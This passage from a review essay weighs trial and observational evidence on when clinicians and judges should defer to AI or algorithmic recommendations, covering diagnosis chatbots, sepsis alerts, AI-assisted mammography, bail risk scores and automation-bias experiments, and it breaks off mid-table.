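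One explanation for the first result was that doctors lacked practice in questioning a chatbot. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 standing instructions for working with a doctor. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the model then listed where they agreed and criticised each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own and 43 gave their own first.

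Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The unaided score of 75% came from the 43 doctors in the second group, who answered once before seeing the model's opinion, so some of their improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score.

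The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on these decisions than those who saw it second. In the second group, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after doctors saw the opinion, so it usually helped but sometimes led a doctor to abandon a better answer.

Everett and colleagues found that asking doctors to answer first, which is meant to keep the two opinions separate, made the model's opinion less independent because the doctors pasted their answers into the chat. Although the researchers had told the model to ignore the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion can write down her own view and show it to the model only after the model has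 answered.

Much stronger models have appeared since these trials, so the gap between the model and the unaided doctor may now be wider. A wider gap would strengthen the case for deferring to the model on written cases, but would not show that a model can get the information such cases contain from a frightened patient who leaves out a symptom.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a person has to supply that information. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in medical situations at home. Each person chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the ten situations and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant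 conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search. The researchers also gave the full written scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| **Models alone** | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| **People using the models** | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

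People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as people with one, and they were better at naming a relevant condition.

Part of the loss came from users' incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The user added symptoms later in only seven of these. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below their score when given the full text.

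The rest of the loss came afterwards, when people left correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third were right. People's final lists were hardly more accurate, so people could barely tell which suggestions were right. Someone who wrote down everything the model suggested would have named a relevant condition about twice as often, along with several wrong ones.

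But deferring to the model was also dangerous. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A user who has only one conversation can't know which kind of advice she has received.

The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people would do when using them, and neither did tests in which another language model played the patient. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. A developer who claims that a newer model does should test it with people, because answering exam questions is a different task from helping people.

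### Real consultations in Kenya

Trials with real patients are rarer. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from Penda, the county government and OpenAI, compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors (Muriuki, 2025, *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*).

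*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in 16 of Penda's clinics, which tested whether patients benefited. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. They phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. A panel of family doctors then decided whether treatment had failed, for instance because the patient had come back with the same symptoms or someone had missed a diagnosis.

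Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The raw failure rate can be higher with the tool even though the adjusted estimate is lower, because the two groups were not spread evenly across clinics. In one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it.

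The data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit, but its results make a large one unlikely.

Yet the officers' notes clearly improved. The panel rated 2,000 of them, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high with the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives this finding in its headline and the result for patients in the text below. Because the tool checks notes, it may improve them more than it improves care. Many of the patients also had infections that probably would have cleared up under either plan.

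In the trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed the advice completely in 195 cases and partly in 573. The panel thought their choice to follow it or not was justified in just 284 cases.

Judging by the panel's ratings, these officers should have deferred more to the AI. But in the same trial, ratings improved considerably without a measurable change in patients' health.

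### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals used some programs widely before outsiders had tested them. The best-known example is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, included the alert in its product. The company reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 for ranking patients by sepsis risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

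In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis alert on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the threshold they examined, the alert missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it flagged 18% of hospital stays. About one in eight of the flagged patients had sepsis. Sánchez treats this validation as part of the main evidence that a model can fail in use without anyone noticing.

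Epic's published figures didn't hold for patients at that hospital, and a doctor who relied on them could hardly have noticed this from her own cases.

Later results are more encouraging. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied another machine-learning alert, TREWS, at five American hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they had received antibiotics, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study did not randomise which alerts got a quick response. Doctors may respond faster on quieter wards or to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise, and these patients might have done better anyway.

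*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reported a randomised trial of about 60,000 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, where wards switched on an electronic sepsis alert in a random order. The alert used a published rule based on three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion), not AI. It reduced the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days by about 15%.

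A sepsis alert can save lives when staff respond to it, and it doesn't have to be opaque to do so. A hospital that wants to buy an opaque alert should ask how it compares with the three-sign rule, as well as with no alert.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Some of the strongest evidence for AI in medicine comes from breast screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) recruited women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022, and its results cover 105,915 of them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

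Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, designed so that each score would go to about a tenth of scans. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher. The radiologists were told to read the scan before turning on these marks, but they could see the risk score from the start. The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, so that they would recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers in women with high scores.

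Radiologists still read every scan and decided whom to recall. The table combines the earlier results with the final ones, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
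| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In screening, radiologists using AI did 44% less reading, found 29% more cancers, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. This is a clear improvement in the screening process, but it is harder to say whether it makes women healthier.

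The MASAI trial mainly compared rates of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. These matter because they include tumours that radiologists missed and tumours that grew quickly. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI was not much worse than standard reading. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than with standard reading.

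The observed interval cancer rate with AI was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Since 18% is within the 20% limit, the program passed. Press reports overstated the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, since the data also fit no reduction or a modest increase. An expert panel repeated the figure in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* but noted that it was not statistically significant. The absolute difference was 0.21 per 1,000 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, or about one fewer interval cancer for every 4,800 women screened.

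The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but easy to misread. The percentages correspond to 338 of about 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of about 355 in the other. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. The AI group's total is larger because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, while only about 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not otherwise have been found within two years.

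Some of the 76 extra cancers would have appeared later, and the women may have benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them did no good. Hernström and colleagues have some evidence that there were not many of these harmless cancers. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. But as Sánchez points out, MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

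Trials of AI in colonoscopy, which Sánchez also reviews, have the same limitation. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 55% of patients when a program highlighted suspicious growths during the examination, compared with 40% without it. The gain was mainly in small growths, and the researchers did not measure how many patients later developed cancer.

Ordinary screening programmes have had improvements similar to MASAI's. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that German radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, in a study of 463,094 women. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false alarms fell. The comparisons were not randomised, but they make it less likely that MASAI's result depended on its 16 radiologists or on one company's program.

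### Following the system or using it as an aid

The MASAI trial, sometimes treated as evidence for letting AI read mammograms, tested two kinds of reliance at once. The clinics let the program decide how many radiologists read each scan, and as a result more than nine in ten scans had a single reader. The program only advised radiologists on whom to recall. We can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans, showing radiologists the scores or marking the images.

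The radiologists rejected much of Transpara's advice. The AI system labelled 655 women's scans as extra-high risk, and the instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them, or about 255. If they had recalled all 655, the total number of women recalled would have risen by about 400 from 1,110, an increase of over a third.

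The whole AI group had only about 82 interval cancers. Even if all of them had been among those 400 women, at least 318 of the extra recalls would have found no cancer that surfaced before the next screening. In this sense, the radiologists were right in at least about 80% of these overrides. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, as in the earlier example, they needed to be right in at least 91%, and we can't tell from the published totals whether they were.

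A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD, which compared different ways of reading the same women's mammograms, came closer to testing full deference. According to the meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found 2% fewer, which was within the trial's limit for non-inferiority. Even when AI read the scans alone, radiologists discussed the ones it flagged before anyone recalled a woman, so AI replaced only the first reading.

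Sánchez describes a trial in which a program screened 900 diabetic patients for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking the images. It correctly identified 87% of those with the disease and 91% of those without it. Many people with diabetes live far from an eye specialist, so without the program they may not be examined at all. This is a good reason to use it, but the trial did not measure whether fewer patients went blind.

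Most of the other trials compared doctors who had AI with doctors who didn't. They can show that AI is a useful aid, but not that doctors should stop using their own judgement, because no group of patients received the system's recommendation unchanged. The vignette studies did score the model alone, but on cases where no one could be harmed.

A screening programme could test deference to the AI by randomly assigning half of the women the AI labels as extra-high risk to automatic recall and letting radiologists decide about the rest. After two years, it could compare the cancers found, the interval cancers and the number of healthy women recalled in each group. In MASAI, the AI labelled about 12 in every 1,000 women as extra-high risk, so a programme would have to screen some 80,000 women to find 1,000 for the test.

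## Whether judges improve on algorithms when they overrule them

Most medical trials don't show what would have happened if doctors had simply followed the program. American courts provide more evidence, because many judges see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant awaiting trial, and often overrule it.

Soon after an arrest, a judge makes a bail decision, which usually takes a few minutes. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, demand a deposit of money, or keep the defendant in jail. The decision is supposed to depend only on the risk that the defendant will miss court or, in most places, commit another crime, and not on guilt or punishment. Because the goal is narrow, researchers can measure how well judges meet it.

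### The outcomes nobody sees

Court records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released, such as whether they would have missed a court date. The judge's decisions therefore determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose an algorithm rates 100 defendants as low risk and would release them all. A judge releases 80 and jails the other 20. Of the 80 released, 8 (10%) miss court. A researcher might apply that 10% rate to all 100 and estimate that 10 would have missed court under the algorithm. That estimate is right only if 2 of the 20 jailed defendants would have missed court had they been released.

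| Jailed defendants who would have missed court | Missed dates if the algorithm had released all 100 | Effect of assuming 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 8 | Flatters the judge |
| 2 of 20 | 10 | None |
| 10 of 20 | 18 | Flatters the algorithm |

If 10 of the 20 people the judge jailed would have missed court, she had noticed something the algorithm lacked. If none would have, she jailed all 20 for nothing. The court's records look the same in both cases, and the researcher's estimate doesn't show which one is true.

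Many courts assign cases by rota, so judges on the same rota receive similar defendants. Some of these judges release far more defendants than others. Researchers can therefore use the people released by a very lenient judge to estimate roughly how those jailed by a stricter judge would have behaved if released.

### Replacing judges in New York

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this idea in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of about 750,000 New York City cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release, so they remove the 10 that the algorithm scored as riskiest, as if those 10 had been jailed. If fewer of the remaining 80 missed court than of the stricter judge's 80, the algorithm chose the extra 10 to jail better than the stricter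 judge did.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their algorithm could cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% without increasing crime, or cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people. They used "crime" mainly to mean failing to appear in court, because New York law required bail judges to consider only that risk.

The algorithm would also release some people whom even lenient judges had jailed, so these figures partly rely on an estimate of how those people would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar predicted risk. The estimate is too favorable to the algorithm if judges had good reasons for jailing them that the records omit, although Kleinberg and colleagues found that such reasons would have to matter a great deal to cancel the gains. No judge saw the algorithm's output, so the study is about replacing judges rather than advising them.

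A judge who jails apparently safe defendants might know something about them, or might just be strict. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), the economist Ashesh Rambachan looked for decisions that neither possibility could explain. Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants, 40% of whom miss court, but jails members of another group, of whom at most 25% would have missed court. Unless she has a legitimate reason to hold the groups to different standards, neither strictness nor private knowledge can explain both choices. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. The true share could be much higher, because his test counts a judge as mistaken only when it can rule out both other explanations.

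### Sixty-two judges who saw a score

The New York studies leave open whether a judge who has seen a score can improve on it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines this using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age, previous convictions and pending charges. It converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and recommends jail for anyone who gets a 6 for new arrests.

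The judges overruled 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to jail. But an override may only mean that a judge is stricter or more lenient than the people who set the cut-off. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues moved the cut-off to match each judge's release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 83% with the lowest scores.

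They still needed to know how all of those low-scoring defendants would have behaved if released, including the ones in jail. For each cut-off, they compared judges who released different shares of the defendants below it, and extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released them all. Many real judges came close to that, so they didn't have to extend the trend far. The results depend heavily on this method. When the researchers ignored the rota and allowed for every possibility about the jailed defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

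Angelova and colleagues used the rota to estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion added 2.4 percentage points to the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The researchers kept the 90% and 10% figures in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted.

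These results hold regardless of how bad each kind of error is considered to be. If a judge and the algorithm release the same number of people, and more of the people the judge releases cause trouble, then the judge must also have jailed more people who would have caused none. The findings were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only violent crime, which makes it less likely that the judges were pursuing a different legal aim. However, arrests are an imperfect measure of crime.

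### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overruled the score about as often as the others, at similar risk levels and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. The two groups also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues trace the difference to facts that the score ignores. The judges generally decided before the hearing, using a written report and without speaking to the defendant. The report gave the score, the charges and the defendant's housing situation, and court staff could add warnings, such as a threat to a witness. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the staff's warnings, which are strong predictors. They also jailed more low-risk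 defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

The researchers then built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges did better than the model's predictions of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered was helping them, while the weaker judges did worse than the predictions of theirs. In a survey, weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while better judges put more on mental health, drug use and money. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and it can't show that a weak judge would improve by copying a good one.

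These findings are a problem for Lange's rule that a user may decline to defer to a system when she has independent reasons it plausibly did not consider. Every judge in the city had such reasons, because the report listed facts that the score left out. Most of them made matters worse when they acted on their own view, but the other 10% show that the rule can work for people who know which facts to use.

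However, a court can't simply let only the best judges overrule the score. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show which judges are the best.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report results less favourable to the algorithm. They studied 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge also saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on their age and criminal record.

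The trial can estimate how the PSA changes the number of unnecessary cash bails, even though nobody knows how many people who had to post cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. Because of random assignment, the cases with the PSA and the cases without it should include about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. If the judge releases 20 more of these people when the PSA is available, the judge must also be imposing about 20 fewer unnecessary cash bails.

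Seeing the PSA made little difference. The judge's decisions matched its recommendations in about 75% of cases when the judge saw it and 70% when the judge did not. Seeing it did not significantly reduce the judge's mistakes, and the share of defendants who had to post cash bail was about 25% either way.

No defendant had bail set by the PSA alone, so the researchers worked out what it would have done from the cases where it disagreed with the judge. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that in 195 of the 943 cases the judge decided without seeing the PSA, the judge chose a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail. In 89, it was the other way round.

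Suppose that police arrested a third of the 195 again, which is an invented share. The PSA would then have imposed unnecessary cash bail on 130 people and avoided 65 mistaken releases. How the other 89 would have behaved without cash bail is unknown, but the extremes are easy to work out:

| | If none of the 89 would have been arrested | If all 89 would have been arrested |
|---|---|---|
| **Extra unnecessary cash bails under the PSA** | 130 − 89 = 41 | 130 |
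| **Extra mistaken releases under the PSA** | −65 | 89 − 65 = 24 |

The PSA results in more unnecessary cash bail than the judge in both columns. But it makes fewer errors overall in the first column, so which is better there depends on how bad each kind of error is. The judge does better in both columns only if one unnecessary cash bail is worse than about 1.6 mistaken releases (65 divided by 41).

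The real results follow the same pattern. The PSA alone led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail. For new crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judge was better overall only if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that, the data didn't settle the question, and the PSA wasn't clearly better at any weighting they tried. Their summary, that replacing the judge gives worse results, is therefore a little too strong for readers who consider the two errors equally bad. For violent crime, which is rarer, the threshold in the 2024 version is only 0.35.

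Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, and asked it to decide whether to require cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge, and it more often required cash bail when it was unnecessary. This is weak evidence about AI in general, because nobody had trained the model on what past defendants did.

### Why the two studies differ

Much of the disagreement could come from the cut-off. Angelova and colleagues always compared a judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations unadjusted. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%. An invented group of 100 defendants, 20 of whom would commit a new crime if released without bail, shows how much this difference can matter.

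| | Bail set | Of the 20, how many get bail | Unnecessary bail | Mistaken releases | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | 25 | 9 | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| **Algorithm, own cut-off** | 36 | 13 | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| **Algorithm, judge's rate** | 25 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The algorithm ranks these defendants better than the judge does, but its recommendations produce more errors because the cut-off is too harsh. So both studies could be right. The published Wisconsin results don't show whether the PSA would have done better than the judge at the same bail rate.

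The studies also measured different things. The Wisconsin study looked at decisions about cash bail, which some defendants pay to go home, and its main outcome was new crime. The study in the mid-Atlantic city looked at decisions about whom to keep in jail, and it also counted missed court dates. In Wisconsin, the same judge made decisions with and without the PSA. Skill varied so much among the 62 judges in the other study that a different judge in Wisconsin might have produced a different result.

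Angelova and colleagues get a single estimate, but they have to extend a trend beyond what they observed and assume that judges care only about the risks named in the law. Ben-Michael and colleagues make weaker assumptions, namely that defendants didn't know whether the judge had seen the PSA and that seeing it in one case didn't influence the next. As a result, they can give only a range for the PSA alone. They also analysed interim data, from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and present the results as an illustration of their method.

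For a court deciding whether to defer to an algorithm, the difference between ranking defendants by risk and setting a cut-off matters more than the dispute over whether judges or algorithms did better. Judges may have good reason to accept the ranking, but the cut-off reflects someone's view of how much risk justifies bail.

### Recommendations that give judges cover

Judges' decisions changed when Kentucky added a recommendation to its risk score without changing the score. Court officers already told judges over the phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

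Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, who got the new recommendation, with those just above it, who didn't. The law had also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases and adjusted for the rest. After that adjustment, the recommendation itself was estimated to increase lenient bail by 30% to 40% for cases near the cutoff.

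A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, even though the score could hardly have given judges new information about them.

Albright's explanation is that recommendations shield judges from some of the blame. If a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation, and the legislature shares the criticism. A judge who goes against a recommendation is more exposed. So people may follow a system without believing that its recommendations are better than their own judgment, and a high rate of agreement is poor evidence of that belief.

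The study doesn't show whether the additional lenient decisions were good ones. Before the law, judges had set lenient bail in only 32% of cases, but the recommendation covered 90%. The state could have matched existing practice by setting the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) also found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants followed it less.

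### Which of these tools people could inspect

Most of this research is about scores that anyone could work out by hand.

| Tool | Could people inspect it? |
|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues' New York algorithm | Not in any useful way. It combines a large number of decision trees. |
| Mid-Atlantic city's score | Yes. Judges had training in the points system and a full list of its factors. |
| PSA in Wisconsin | Yes. A fixed formula turns a short list of facts into a recommendation. |
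| Llama 3 in Wisconsin | No. It is a large neural network. |
| Kentucky's score | Yes. It was a checklist, though judges heard only the risk level. |

The evidence on overrides therefore bears on deference, not opacity. Unlike a doctor using an image-reading program, the mid-Atlantic judges could see exactly what their score took into account, yet most of them still chose their overrides badly. Being able to inspect a tool isn't enough to make people good at correcting it. Judges might do even worse with an opaque tool, since they would also have to guess which factors it already included, but none of these studies tested that.

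It is also unclear whether courts would gain much from an opaque tool. Angelova and colleagues found that the city's points system predicted misconduct nearly as well as the kind of algorithm Kleinberg and colleagues built. This fits Rudin's claim that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the data are facts about people.

### Beyond the courtroom

Failing to improve on an algorithm is common outside the courts too. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider small.

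When people were better than the AI at a task, combining the two tended to produce better results than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make its results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. Combining people and AI hurt performance most clearly in tasks that required a decision, and worked better in tasks where people created something, such as a text.

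The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI systems have since overtaken people at more tasks, so human involvement may now reduce accuracy in more of them, unless people have become better at telling when to step in. In the 2026 trial in which doctors discussed written cases with GPT-4, the doctors did no better than the model alone, which is consistent with this.

People don't always perform better with AI than without it. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, argue that bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse in many fields. They also cite a trial by the nonprofit METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now well out of date, but the developers' mistake still matters because people who can't tell whether a system is helping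 them have little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

In almost all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person and an AI worked on the same decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to show whether that is better. The Swedish screening trial did something similar by using the program to determine how many radiologists should read each scan.

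## Whether experts notice wrong recommendations

Most of the judges who overruled a risk score would have done better to follow it. Experts can also make the opposite mistake of following a wrong recommendation. Rules that keep a human in charge of an AI system rely on the human to catch its errors. A brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health-care quality, warns that this doesn't always happen.

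Automation bias of this kind is hard to study in ordinary records because nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong. In an experiment, researchers can insert wrong recommendations and see who catches them.

### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

Qazi and colleagues ran such an experiment in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, which the doctors could consult or ignore. They could also use their normal reference works. A randomly chosen half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put serious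 errors into three of the six recommendations.

Three doctors graded the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which advice each participant had received. The average score was 85% with unaltered advice and 73% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 20. The participating doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90% of cases with unaltered advice and 76% with the errors.

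The loss on the three cases with wrong recommendations was probably much larger than 14 points. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole difference came from the cases with wrong ones, where it averaged about 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some did not see the errors.

The doctors could still be misled by wrong recommendations after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all of them had taken it.

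The researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect. A misleading note from a colleague may also lead a doctor to make a mistake, and that would not be called automation bias. To settle this, a trial would need to give another group of doctors the same wrong text under a different label, such as a consultant's opinion. If those doctors lost just as many points, the problem would be wrong information in general, but if they lost fewer, doctors would be giving AI advice too much credit because it came from AI.

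*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used a control of this kind with 372 Danish family doctors. The doctors assessed written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a test result. Some saw the result presented as an AI prediction, and others saw it presented as an ordinary dipstick test with the same accuracy. A planted-error trial could use the same design.

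The best remedy depends on why doctors accept wrong advice from chatbots, though the patient is equally badly off either way. If doctors trust chatbots too much, it makes sense to teach them about chatbots' weaknesses. If they are bad at rejecting plausible wrong advice from any source, hospitals would do better to have someone check the case independently.

The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, whereas Goh and colleagues' trial did. The 28-point difference on the affected cases therefore combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. Suppose doctors score 85% on those cases with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. If they would have scored 75% alone, the wrong advice lowered their score by 18 points. If they would have scored 60% alone, it lowered their score by only 3 points, and the other 25 points are help they didn't get.

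The same team then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). In this study, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time everyone's advice contained errors in three of the six. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average verdict of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

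So the warning helped, though perhaps only a little. It may help less against errors ChatGPT makes by itself. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice but not the other three models, so those models could detect the errors fairly easily. If ChatGPT gets a case wrong by itself, the other models may get it wrong too.

### Doctors who could see that the AI was wrong

In these trials, doctors had to find the error by reasoning about a case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors the results of their own treatment decisions, which should have made the error easier to find.

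In two experiments, 223 doctors imagined treating an invented disease with a new drug. Each saw 60 patients. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were useless because the drug had the same effect on both groups.

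For 105 of the doctors, the drug worked. Patients recovered 70% of the time with it and 20% without it. For the other 118, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered either way. At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference the drug made to the recovery rate in percentage points, so 50 for the working drug and 0 for the useless one.

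| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working drug:** share treated | 89% | 56% | |
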